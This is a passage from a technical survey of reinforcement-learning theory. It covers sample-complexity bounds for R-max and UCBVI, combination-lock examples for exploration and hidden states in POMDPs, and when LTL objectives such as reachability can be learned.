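Much of this number comes from a loose step in the proof. Brafman and Tennenholtz allow for an error of K1^(−1/3) in each estimated probability, although the error of an average shrinks faster, like one over the square root of the number of samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, reduces the requirement to about 86 million tries per pair with the rest of the proof unchanged. Kearns and Singh wrote that they had not seriously tried to minimise their bounds and expected a practical version to do considerably better on natural problems.

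### Lowering the polynomial

Later work found two larger savings.

R-max estimates every transition probability separately, but planning needs only the average value of the next state, which is one number for each state-action pair. The number of samples needed to estimate it depends on the range of possible values, not on the number of states. However, the agent computes these values from the same data, so errors in the values and in their estimated averages can reinforce each other. Szita and Szepesvári solved this with Mormax, a version of R-max that collects a fresh batch of samples for a pair before changing its estimate again. For discounted reward, Mormax's limit on the number of mistakes grows linearly with the number of states, whereas the best earlier limit for R-max grew with its square. For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and an error of a tenth of the maximum value, the limit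 falls from about 3 × 10⁹ to 6 × 10⁸, leaving out constants and logarithms.

R-max also wastes samples because it treats a pair as completely unknown until the agent has tried it K1 times. UCBVI, which Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017 for episodic problems, uses every sample as soon as it is collected. It plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus to each action's reward. The bonus keeps the agent optimistic but shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.

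The size of the bonus determines the regret. Here S and A are short for |S| and |A|, and transitions may depend on the step within the episode, so the agent has SAH combinations of state, action and step to learn about. After n tries of one of them, the bonus is roughly √(V/n), where V is the variance of the value of the next state. Over all visits to that combination, the bonuses add up to about √(V × visits). Since the reward still to come can be as large as H, V could be as large as H² at each step, and a crude estimate would give a total variance of H³ per episode. But an episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so the variances along an episode add up to only about H² on average. Over K episodes, the total regret is then at most of the order of

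√(SAH × H²K) = √(SAH³K).

The average loss per episode is √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε after SAH³/ε² episodes.

For years this rate held only after a long initial period, called the burn-in. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the burn-in for each earlier algorithm. UCBVI reaches the optimal rate only after S³AH³ episodes, which is 32 million for 10 states, 4 actions and H = 20. UCB-Advantage needs S⁶A⁴H²⁷, or about 3 × 10⁴³ episodes for the same problem, so although it is optimal in the limit, it has no useful guarantee for any feasible run.

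A transition model has about S² entries for each action, and earlier analyses of algorithms that build such a model worked only when the sample size was far above S². Zhang and colleagues analysed the case where the sample size grows only linearly with S. They proved that a modified version of the MVP algorithm achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every number of episodes. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to an agent that must find a good policy for each of M reward functions, and shows that this multiplies the number of episodes only by a factor of log M, or about 7 for a thousand reward functions.

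*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for discounted reward with a simulator, model-based methods now achieve the optimal rate of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples even when data are very scarce. It is still unknown whether model-free methods, which estimate values directly and use less memory, can be optimal in all regimes.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

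The lower bound for episodic problems comes from an MDP with only two states. In a slightly simplified version, a fishing season lasts H days and a boat earns 1 on each day it is afloat. Every morning the crew chooses one of A routes. All but one of them wreck the boat with probability 1/H, and the remaining route is slightly safer. A wrecked boat earns nothing until the next season. The safest route can differ from one day of the season to another, and outcomes on other days don't help identify it.

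Suppose H = 20, an ordinary route has a 5 percent risk, and the safest route has a 4 percent risk. A crew that always takes the safest route earns 13.9 a season on average, and one that always takes ordinary routes earns 12.8. To tell the two risks apart, the crew has to try a route on the order of 0.05/0.01² = 500 times. Each day of the season, the crew faces a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines.

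The same calculation explains the factor of H³. Suppose the safest route is safer than the others by Δ. Choosing a wrong route adds Δ to the risk of losing about H/2 further days of catch, and the crew makes this choice on H days, so it loses on the order of ΔH² per season. For this loss to be about ε, Δ must be about ε/H². Detecting such a difference takes about H³/ε² tries, which is the variance of one try, about 1/H, divided by Δ². For any given day, the crew gets at most one try per season, and it has A routes to compare, so it needs about AH³/ε² seasons. Chen and colleagues then combine S/2 independent copies of the problem and start each episode in a random one, which gives SAH³/ε².

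One power of H arises because the safest route varies from day to day. If the route stayed the same all season, a boat could try it up to H times in one season, and the same argument would give only SAH²/ε². The other two powers come from the scale of the rewards. An error of ε = 2 in a total reward of up to 20 is an error of 0.1 in the average, and SAH²/ε² equals SA divided by the square of the average error, with no H. Chen and colleagues describe work on "horizon-free" learning, which assumes that the total reward of an episode is at most 1 and that transitions do not depend on the step. Its regret bounds hardly grow with the length of the episode. For comparison, R-max's total of |S||A|K1 tries grows with the cube of T.

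### The same example with current bounds

For the problem with 10 states and 4 actions, an average error of 0.1 over 20 steps corresponds to ε = 2 in total reward. The optimal rate then gives

10 × 4 × 20³ / 2² = 80,000 episodes,

or 1.6 million steps. If transitions do not depend on the step, the rate of SAH²/ε² gives 4,000 episodes, or 80,000 steps. This agrees with the discounted bound for a simulator with γ = 0.95, which also gives 80,000 samples, or 2,000 for each state-action pair.

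These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which can greatly increase the number of episodes needed. The regret bound of Zhang and colleagues contains the fifth power of log(SAHK/δ) under the square root. With δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound on average loss falls below 2 only after about 7.5 × 10¹² episodes.

The bounds for most earlier algorithms have a logarithmic factor because their bonus contains one that never shrinks. Zamir and colleagues use a bonus whose logarithm shrinks as visits accumulate. With smaller bonuses the agent sometimes underestimates the value of a state, so the usual proof no longer works, and they had to bound the effect of these underestimates. The leading term in their bound on the number of episodes is about 300,000 in the example. But the bound has another term, H³S³A·log⁴(eHSA)·log(2/δ), which does not depend on ε and is 4 × 10¹¹.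 The leading term is larger only when ε is below about 0.0017, an error of less than 0.0001 in the average reward.

| Bound | Counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R-max, all 40 pairs | tries of unknown pairs | 2 × 10¹³ |
| R-max with Hoeffding's inequality | tries of unknown pairs | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Zhang and colleagues, with logarithms | episodes of 20 steps | 7.5 × 10¹² |
| Zamir and colleagues, all terms | episodes of 20 steps | 4 × 10¹¹ |
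| Optimal rate, transitions depend on the step | episodes of 20 steps | 80,000 |
| Optimal rate, transitions do not depend on the step | episodes of 20 steps | 4,000 |

The lower bound has loose constants too. The largest average loss that the two-state proof by Chen and colleagues establishes is H/384 per episode, or about 0.05 when H is 20. The proof therefore does not rule out a learner that comes within 2 of the optimum straight away. So 80,000 episodes are neither guaranteed to be enough nor proven to be necessary. Theorists know how the number of episodes needed grows with S, A, H and 1/ε, but for a problem of this size the proven upper and lower bounds on that number still differ by many orders of magnitude.

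### What the theorem assumes

The agent must know which actions it can take, because optimism about untried actions only helps with actions the agent is aware of. Halpern and colleagues note that R-max does not require the agent to know all the states in advance, since the agent can add a state to its model when it first arrives there. For agents that still have actions to discover, they modified R-max into an algorithm called URMAX.

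Rewards must also have an upper limit, R_max. If scouting gives a reward of a million on one trip in a million and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 1 per trip, but a crew that tries it 10,000 times has a 99 percent chance of seeing no reward at all. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggested that an agent that doesn't know R_max could start with a guess and raise it whenever it saw a reward at least that large, though they did not prove that this works. The results of Halpern and colleagues imply that an agent can learn in polynomial time without knowing R_max.

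An agent that doesn't know T runs the algorithm with ever larger values of T, so planning takes longer and longer. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that T eventually becomes exponential in the true mixing time, and each plan then takes exponentially long to compute. They did not consider this a serious problem, because by then the agent has already played near-optimally for exponentially many steps.

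The number of states has to be manageable, because every bound in this section grows at least in proportion to it. For the robot with 20 on-off sensors, 4 actions, H = 20 and ε = 2, the optimal rate gives about 8 billion episodes. The lower bound rules out a better rate unless the agent can use some structure that the states share.

Finally, the agent must be able to tell which state it is in. If two rooms look identical to a robot that runs E3 or R-max, it counts the outcomes from both as if they came from one state. The resulting frequencies depend on how often the robot visited each room and may not be accurate for either.

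## Exponential time from undirected exploration and from hidden states

E3 and R-max learn in polynomial time because they plan routes to whatever they have not yet tried, and because they can observe their current state. An agent that lacks either advantage may need exponential time. The combination lock illustrates both cases.

The lock is a chain of 20 states with four actions in each. One action, the right one, takes the agent to the next state, and the other three send it back to the start. The right action can differ from state to state, and the agent doesn't know in advance which it is. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking the right action in the last state, and nothing otherwise. An episode lasts 20 steps, so after one wrong action the agent has too little time left to reach the end. It therefore opens the lock only if all 20 of its actions are right.

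### Random and directed play on a visible lock

Suppose the agent can see which state it is in. If it chooses every action at random, it opens the lock about once every 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) episodes. At one episode a second, opening the lock takes 35,000 years on average.

A directed explorer records where each action led. It goes to the furthest state it has reached and tries a new action there. If that action sends it back to the start, it rules that action out and returns to try another. Outcomes are deterministic, so one try of each of the 80 state-action pairs is enough. At most 60 of the pairs are wrong, so the lock opens by the 61st episode. Without episodes, the agent can set off again as soon as it lands back at the start, and an attempt that ends with a wrong action in state k takes k steps. The total is at most 650 steps, or 335 on average if the right actions are chosen at random.

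The lock itself is easy, so the exponential time comes from how the first learner explores. Even a directed explorer has to spend steps walking back up the chain. Langford, in *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, used the same kind of lock to prove that every algorithm with a guarantee like E3's needs on the order of T|S||A| exploratory actions in the worst case, which is 1,600 here, ignoring constants.

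Many practical programs use ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action that currently looks best. (This ε is unrelated to the error ε in "ε-optimal".) Langford states in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that on some locks this method needs on the order of |A|^|S| explorations to find a near-optimal policy. Until the lock first opens, the agent has no evidence that any action is better than another. A small reward at the start of the chain would slow learning further, because the agent would keep going back for it.

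### From random walks to optimistic values

Researchers first studied this problem in Q-learning, which keeps a table with one estimate for each state-action pair. After each step, the agent moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If all estimates start at zero and only reaching the goal gives a reward, they all stay at zero until the first reward, so the table holds no record of what the agent has tried. Whitehead (1991) pointed out that such an agent, choosing at random between actions with equal estimates, performs a random walk until it first reaches the goal.

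Whitehead analysed a random walk in state spaces where every action can be undone and the probabilities that a random action increases or reduces the distance to the goal are the same everywhere except at the edge. If an increase is more likely than a reduction, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the space, and the base is the ratio of the two probabilities. If they are 55% and 45%, every ten extra levels multiply the time by about seven. Whitehead expected such odds to be common in practice, since a robot that fits engine parts together at random will usually make things worse. He proposed that the learner get help from other agents, either a critic who comments on its actions or peers whose behaviour it can watch. With this help, the search time grew at most linearly with the number of states.

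*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) calculates how long random walks take to reach the goal on several chains. One is a lock with a single action in the first state and two in each later state. With n states, including the goal, the walk takes 3 × 2^(n−2) − 2 steps on average, or 786,430 for n = 20. On another chain, called quicksand, a mistake sets the agent back by only one state, but two of the three actions in each interior state are mistakes. With 20 states, the walk takes 2.1 million steps on average. Random play can therefore take exponentially long on a chain even if no action sends the agent back by more than one state.

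An agent can also take exponential time if its only rule is to choose the action it has tried least often in the current state, as Koenig proved. Claude Shannon used this rule in the late 1940s for an electronic mouse that searched a maze, and E3 uses it for balanced wandering. Suppose an agent on the four-action lock cycles through each state's actions, with the correct one always last. It then moves forward on only every fourth visit to a state. To open the lock, it has to visit state 20 four times, state 19 sixteen times, and the first state 4²⁰ times. The total over all states is 1.5 trillion steps, exactly the average for random play without episodes. E3 avoids this by planning its way through known states.

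Thrun's *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (1992) distinguished undirected exploration, such as random or ε-greedy action selection, from directed exploration, in which the agent seeks out parts of the environment it knows little about. According to Koenig, Thrun showed that Q-learning takes only polynomial time if the agent also keeps counters and uses them to choose its actions.

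Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-learning needs no such addition if every action carries a penalty or the initial estimates are high instead of zero. In deterministic problems with n states and no duplicate actions, the agent then reaches the goal in O(n³) steps.

The step penalty works because every step now changes the table of estimates. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the estimates start at zero, there is no discounting, and each update fully replaces the old estimate. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. When it moves from state s to state s′, it replaces the best estimate in s with the best estimate in s′ minus 1, so the sum of all estimates changes by the best estimate in s′, minus the best estimate in s, minus 1. Over a whole run the best estimates nearly cancel, because each step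 begins in the state where the last one ended. The sum therefore falls by about 1 per step. No estimate can fall below minus the true number of steps to the goal, which is at most 21 for any state-action pair in the lock. With 80 pairs, the sum can fall by at most 1,680, so the agent must open the lock within about 1,700 steps.

This is a form of the optimism in R-max that takes little computation, since an untried action keeps its high initial value while the values of tried actions fall. Koenig's analysis of Q-learning covers only deterministic problems. If outcomes are random, a few unlucky tries can push the estimate for a good action so low that a greedy agent never takes it again.

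### When random exploration is enough

Random exploration works in many problems. In a corridor of 20 rooms, where one action moves the agent left and another moves it right, random exploration takes 380 steps on average to get from one end to the other. On the 20-state quicksand chain, it takes 2.1 million steps on average, although the shortest path is 19 steps in both.

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, looked for properties that separate such cases. They studied an agent that acts at random for a fixed number of steps and then follows the best policy according to its Q-learning estimates. An earlier theorem by Even-Dar and Mansour bounds the time Q-learning needs in terms of the *covering length*, the number of steps the agent needs to try every state-action pair with probability at least one half. If the covering length is polynomial, so is the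 learning time.

Liu and Brunskill bounded the covering length using two properties of the random walk. The first is the share of time the walk spends in each state in the long run. On the visible lock, an agent that acts at random forever spends three quarters of its time in the first state and about three steps in a trillion in the last. The second is an eigenvalue that measures bottlenecks, such as a narrow door between two large rooms. The covering length is polynomial if no state's share of time is too small and no bottleneck is too narrow.

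Both properties depend on the whole MDP, but a simpler condition guarantees that no state's share is too small. Liu and Brunskill call actions *locally symmetric* if, for any two states, the actions that lead from one to the other can be paired with actions that lead back with the same probability. Most grid worlds meet this condition, since a step left undoes a step right. The Atari game Pong roughly meets it too, if the state is described only by the angle at which the ball reaches the paddle, ignoring the ball's speed and the walls. This may explain why programs with ε-greedy exploration learned Pong easily. They struggled for a long time with *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Liu and Brunskill compare to the chain because mistakes in it are hard to undo.

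*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gives the first bounds of this kind for learners that generalise from one state to another. It defines a "myopic exploration gap", which depends on the MDP, the exploration method and the value functions the learner can represent. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this gap, so ε-greedy exploration is efficient when the gap is large.

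### The same lock with its states hidden

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. After each step it receives an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state. Several states may produce the same observation, so a good policy may have to depend on all the agent's past actions and observations.

Suppose a cover now hides the lock, so the agent sees no sign of progress as it enters its 20 actions and learns only at the end whether the lock has opened. A wrong action now jams the lock until the next episode. This simplifies the description without changing the chance of opening the lock, since there was never time for a second attempt. At each step the lock is in one of two hidden states, on track or jammed. The agent knows this, and it knows that there are four actions and 20 steps. It lacks only the key, which is the sequence of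 right actions.

No learner can find the key quickly. To prove this, suppose we draw the key at random from the 4²⁰ possible sequences. The learner may use any method, including a randomized one, but we fix the results of its coin tosses in advance. Until an episode gives a reward, the learner observes the same things whatever the key is, so its choices cannot depend on the key. The list of sequences it will try in its first K episodes if none of them works is therefore fixed before we draw the key. This list has at most K different entries, so it contains the key with probability at most K/4²⁰.

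The learner might also return a good policy by luck, without having opened the lock. To be within less than one half of optimal, a policy has to enter the key with probability greater than one half. It gets no useful observations during the episode either, so the probabilities with which it enters the various sequences do not depend on the key, and they sum to 1. At most one sequence can have a probability greater than one half. Therefore

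chance of success after K episodes ≤ (K + 1) / 4²⁰.

To have an even chance of success, the learner needs about 550 billion episodes. This bound holds on average over all keys, so for every learner there is at least one key on which it does no better. With A actions and H moves, the learner needs at least A^H/2 − 1 episodes. Trying every sequence in turn takes at most A^H episodes, which is about twice the lower bound.

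This bound is unconditional, and a faster computer does not help. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, credit the construction to Krishnamurthy and others (2016) and Jin and others (2020). *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the lock to a bandit problem with one slot machine for every sequence, and adapts the construction to give a lower bound on regret. A failed episode on the hidden lock rules out only one key, whereas one wrong action in the first state of the visible lock rules out a quarter of them.

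Treating each possible history of actions and observations as a state turns any episodic POMDP into an ordinary MDP. R-max then works, but the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the hidden lock has about 370 billion histories of fewer than 20 actions. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of steps.

Hidden information can make learning hard even if it never changes within an episode. In a latent MDP, the environment picks one of several MDPs at the start of each episode without telling the agent which. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Kwon and others (2021) that learning a latent MDP also takes too many samples in the worst case.

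### Planning when the model is known

The hidden lock is hard to learn but trivial to plan for, because someone who knows the key can open it at once. In general, planning in a POMDP is hard too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that computing an optimal policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete.

A planner for a POMDP must track the agent's *belief*, the probability the agent assigns to each hidden state given its history. The number of possible beliefs may grow exponentially with the number of steps. The planner also has to weigh actions that earn reward against actions that only give the agent information, even though all the POMDP's probabilities are given.

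Liu and colleagues cite a result that finding even the best memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, is NP-hard. Estimating the model from data can be at least as hard as *learning parity with noise*, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm, even when the agent has no actions to choose.

These are conditional, worst-case results about computation. If someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems, planning would become easy, but the hidden lock would still take 550 billion episodes.

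### Observations that carry some information

The lower bound for the hidden lock depends on the agent observing nothing useful until the end. Suppose the lock also has an unreliable lamp. After each action, the lamp lights with probability 0.6 if the lock is on track and 0.4 if it has jammed. One reading is weak evidence of the hidden state, but the agent can repeat a test in many episodes. It tries each of the four actions in the first position 370 times and keeps the one after which the lamp lit most often. It then does the same for each later position in turn. By Hoeffding's inequality, the agent has at least a 95 percent chance of finding the whole key. Testing all 80 pairs of position and action takes 80 × 370 = 29,600 episodes, instead of the hundreds of billions needed without the lamp.

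Liu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for POMDPs that they call *weakly revealing*. A POMDP's observation probabilities form a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each hidden state. The weakly revealing condition requires this matrix's smallest singular value to be at least some α > 0. In a weakly revealing POMDP, this value is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's length. The lamp's matrix has columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so its smallest singular value is 0.2. Without the lamp, the columns are identical and the value is zero.

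The condition requires that any two mixtures of states with no state in common, not just any two single states, produce different frequencies of observations. Suppose a third state makes the lamp light half the time. Each state then has its own frequency, but the POMDP is not weakly revealing, because an agent cannot tell the third state from an even mixture of the other two, however many readings it takes.

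The algorithm by Liu and colleagues, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. In each episode, it picks the model in this set whose optimal policy has the highest expected reward, follows that policy and updates the set. On the lock with the lamp, each model corresponds to a key. If the agent repeatedly enters a key whose first mistake is in position 3, the lamp readings gradually rule out all 4¹⁷ keys that begin with the same three actions. For any weakly revealing POMDP, regret over K episodes is at most √K times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the horizon and 1/α, up to logarithmic factors. Jin and others (2020) had already proved polynomial sample complexity under the same condition, but with a more specialised algorithm whose regret guarantee was of order K^(2/3).

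Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. If a lamp stays dark in almost every episode, the agent can only guess until the lamp gives a reading. Liu and colleagues used this idea to prove that any learner needs at least on the order of 1/(αH) episodes, unless trying all the keys takes fewer. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) uses the same construction for a wider class of models.

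The basic condition requires at least as many different observations as hidden states. Many problems have fewer, so Liu and colleagues also gave a version in which the observations over the next m steps, taken together, must carry the information. Learning then takes a number of samples polynomial in |A|^m, and they proved that growth of about |A|^(m−1) is necessary. Suppose the lamp is perfectly reliable but works only after every fifth action. The agent then has to guess the key in four blocks of five actions, each with 4⁵ = 1,024 possibilities, which takes at most 4,096 tries. If the lamp worked only after every tenth action, the maximum would be about 2.1 million.

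*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) shows that hidden states add to the ordinary difficulty of exploration. Its hard example places a fully visible tree of states before a hidden lock. A learner must find which leaf, time and action matter as well as deal with the lock, which puts a factor of H|S||A| in the lower bound.

All these upper bounds count only samples. A direct implementation of the algorithm by Liu and colleagues searches through so many models that its running time can be exponential in H|S|²|A| + H|S||O|, where |O| is the number of observations. For the lock with the lamp, that exponent is 400, ignoring constant factors.

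Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) reduced the computation needed for planning under a similar condition, observability, which requires substantially different beliefs to lead to substantially different distributions of observations. Under this condition, an agent's belief gradually becomes independent of what it observed long ago, so a policy that uses only a short window of recent steps can be nearly optimal. On the lock with the lamp, each step has eight combinations of action and lamp reading. A full history of 19 steps has about 10¹⁷ possible values, but a window of five steps would have only 32,768. The window has to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, which makes the running time quasi-polynomial. They also proved a matching lower bound for planning by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 refuted, so whether planning can be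 faster is again an open question. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites further work that achieves quasi-polynomial time for learning in observable POMDPs, including exploration.

A more recent result concerns observations that identify the state, but only to an agent that knows how to decode them. For example, a camera image may show exactly where a robot is, even though the robot never sees the same image twice and has no rule for recognising places. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) builds a combination lock with such rich observations. The same key of length L applies in each of L consecutive blocks, so an episode lasts L² steps. A learner that starts every episode at the beginning needs a number of samples exponential in L.

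The paper also considers a learner that can restart from other states, drawn from a given distribution. On an ordinary lock this would help greatly, because an agent that starts next to the goal can learn the last action first and then work backwards. The 2026 construction includes decoy states that prevent this, and the paper proves that the learner cannot find an optimal policy efficiently even with such restarts.

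## Goals over an infinite future that no time bound covers

The hidden lock takes exponentially many episodes to learn, but anyone who knows the number of actions and steps can calculate in advance how many are enough. No such number exists for some goals defined over an endless run, such as "eventually reach the good state" or "never enter the bad one".

### Writing goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a language for such conditions. A formula joins simple statements about the current state, such as "goal" or "up", with "and", "or" and "not". It can also use four operators that refer to time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that it holds eventually, and G φ that it always holds. φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and φ holds until then.

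Many standard control problems have short formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is written G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is F G up. With the operators reversed, G F charged means that a robot keeps returning to a charged state forever.

Every run either satisfies or violates a formula, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Reaching the goal after a billion steps counts as much as reaching it after ten. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) argues that formulas are easier to get right than rewards. For example, a designer who wants a warehouse robot to deliver boxes without collisions can write "eventually at the target, and never at an obstacle", instead of weighing a reward for deliveries against a penalty for crashes.

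### Twins that no fixed number of samples can tell apart

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses an MDP with three states to show how a learner fails at such goals: start, good and bad. The agent never leaves the good state or the bad state once it is there. In the start state, action a leads to the good state with probability p, and action b leads to the bad state with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in the start state. A twin MDP is identical except that a and b are swapped. The goal in both is F good, which means that the agent eventually reaches the good state.

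In the first MDP, always choosing a succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, because the agent can keep trying forever. Always choosing b never succeeds. In the twin, the two actions swap roles.

For ε below one half, no policy is ε-optimal in both twins. The agent leaves the start state with probability p at each step whatever it does, so it is certain to leave eventually. The action it takes when it leaves succeeds in one twin and fails in the other, so a policy's success probabilities in the two twins add up to 1, and at least one of them is at most one half.

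The learner can tell the twins apart only by observing an exit from the start state. It sees no exit in N samples with probability at least (1−p)^N. In that case its data fit both twins equally well, so in at least one of them it chooses a bad policy at least half the time. To keep the failure probability below δ in both twins, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1−p), which is about ln(1/(2δ)) / p for small p.

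With δ = 0.05, that is 22 samples for p = 0.1, 2,302 for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001.

No function of |S|, |A|, 1/ε and 1/δ, not even an exponential one, bounds the number of samples needed. For example, a billion samples are not always enough for three states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If p is one in ten billion, the learner has a 90 percent chance of seeing no exit in a billion samples, so it fails in one of the twins with probability at least 45 percent. The same argument works for any other number of samples if p is small enough.

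Neither restarts nor a generative model changes this, because each sample from the start state still has only a chance p of showing an exit. An agent without restarts is even worse off, because it learns which action is right only by reaching the good state or the bad state, and by then the knowledge is no longer useful.

The difficulty comes from repeating a choice that does little harm once. In the first MDP, choosing b once and then a forever lowers the chance of success by only p, but always choosing b lowers it from 1 to 0. The simulation lemma, which lets E3 and R-max rely on an approximate model, gives an error bound proportional to the number of steps, so no positive error in the model is small enough for an endless run.

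### Which formulas are learnable

Yang, Littman and Carbin determined exactly for which LTL formulas a learner can find a near-optimal policy with a number of samples polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε and 1/δ. These are the *finitary* formulas, for which, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the formula. "Up now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. F goal is not, because a run that has not yet reached the goal can still succeed or fail, however long it has lasted.

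To prove that no non-finitary formula is learnable, they build twins for each one. Every such formula has a pattern that leads to one outcome if a run repeats it forever, but the run can still switch to the opposite outcome after any finite number of repetitions. For G F charged, the pattern is "charged" at every step. If the robot is charged in the start state and the good state but not in the bad state, a run satisfies the formula exactly when it ends in the good state. Learning G F charged in these twins is therefore as hard as learning F good.

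For a finitary formula, the learner can use an automaton alongside the MDP to track how much of the formula the run has fulfilled. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the run satisfies the formula within H steps, which turns the task into an ordinary finite-horizon problem. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the bound is still polynomial in the size of the MDP because the formula is fixed.

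Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no algorithm can guarantee a limit on its mistakes for goals of the form "never enter a bad state". In their example, an agent can stay in its first room or move permanently to a second, and one of the two rooms has a tiny chance of an accident at each step. The learner proposes a policy after every step. If an algorithm made at most N bad proposals, more than half of its first 2N + 1 proposals would be near-optimal. But if the accident is rare enough, the learner probably sees no accident in that time, so the same proposals would have to be mostly near-optimal whichever room is dangerous. This is impossible because no policy is near-optimal in both cases.

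Their result also covers long-run average reward, because an agent that earns 1 per step until an accident and 0 afterwards averages 1 only if it stays safe forever. This is another reason Kearns and Singh needed T in their bound.

### Why a bound that depends on T avoids the problem

Suppose the agent only has to reach the good state within T steps. The right action succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^T, which is at most pT. If pT is at most ε, every policy is ε-optimal and the learner can guess. Otherwise 1/p is less than T/ε, so (T/ε) × ln(1/δ) samples from the start state are enough to see an exit with probability 1 − δ. For T = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 30,000 samples are enough for every value of p.

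The ε-return mixing time has the same effect for average reward. Suppose the good state pays 1 per step, and both the good and bad states return the agent to the start with probability p. The right action then earns an average of one half. If the agent begins in the start state, its average reward comes within 0.1 of this after about 2.5/p steps. If it begins in the bad state, it needs about 7.5/p steps, which is the policy's mixing time for ε = 0.1 because the definition covers every start state. Only 3/p steps in the start state are enough to see an exit with 95 percent probability, so the learner has time to find this policy before it counts towards the benchmark.

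A learner that does not know T still cannot determine when it has finished, because however long it has run, p may be so small that no exit has occurred yet. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that an agent could determine when to stop if it had a bound that did not depend on the transition probabilities.

### Finite horizons and discounting

Replacing "eventually" with "within H steps" can restore a guarantee, but it changes which policies count as good. With H = 1,000 and p = 0.000001, even the right action succeeds within the horizon in only about one run in a thousand. A learner that always chooses the wrong action is therefore within 0.001 of optimal for the new goal, although it never achieves the original one. To choose H, a designer needs some idea of how long the task takes.

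Discounting also makes the distant future matter less. If reaching the good state at step k is worth γ^k and γ = 0.99, two runs that agree on their first 459 steps differ in value by at most 0.01. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is an H such that runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that a finite bound exists for every such objective. Geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random time, is uniformly continuous, but F good is not, because its value can change from 0 to 1 at any time.

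In the twins, with γ = 0.99 and p = 1/10,000, even the right action is worth only 0.0098, so every policy is within 0.01 of optimal. Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can either jump a gap, which gets it to its goal half the time and otherwise breaks it, or take one step to a door and wait there. The door opens onto the goal with probability q at each step. Waiting eventually succeeds with probability 1, but for γ = 0.99 it has the higher discounted value only if q is greater than 1/99. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to 1/999.

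Alur and colleagues proved that no choice of rewards and discount factor made without knowing the transition probabilities preserves the optimal policies for every reachability goal, even if the rewards can depend on the whole history. Bozkurt and others showed in 2020 that, for each MDP, suitable rewards do work with a discount factor close enough to 1. How close it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

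### Knowing the smallest probability

Another approach keeps the same goal but assumes more about the environment. If the learner knows that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/1,000, about 3,000 samples from the start state are enough to tell the twins apart with 95 percent confidence.

Such knowledge guarantees a finite bound, but not always a polynomial one. Suppose each action in the start state leads into its own copy of the corridor that takes 20 heads in a row to cross. In one twin, a's corridor ends in the good state and b's in the bad state, and the other twin swaps the ends. Each twin has only 41 states, and every nonzero probability is at least one half. But each attempt reaches the end with probability 1/2^20, so a learner that can only act and restart needs at least 2.4 million attempts for δ = 0.05. Each extra toss adds two states and doubles this number. A learner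 with a generative model avoids the problem by sampling the last step of a corridor directly.

Other kinds of knowledge also help. In the twins, a learner given a list of the possible transitions would know the right action before the first step. Jothimurugan and colleagues also list a known mixing time and bounds on the length of runs as helpful. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses a quantity related to run length, the expected conditional distance.

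A learner without such knowledge can still report a guarantee on how good its policy is. Yang, Littman and Carbin cite an algorithm by Ashok and others (2019) that runs for a set time and returns a policy with the ε it has achieved, though this ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Success without a deadline

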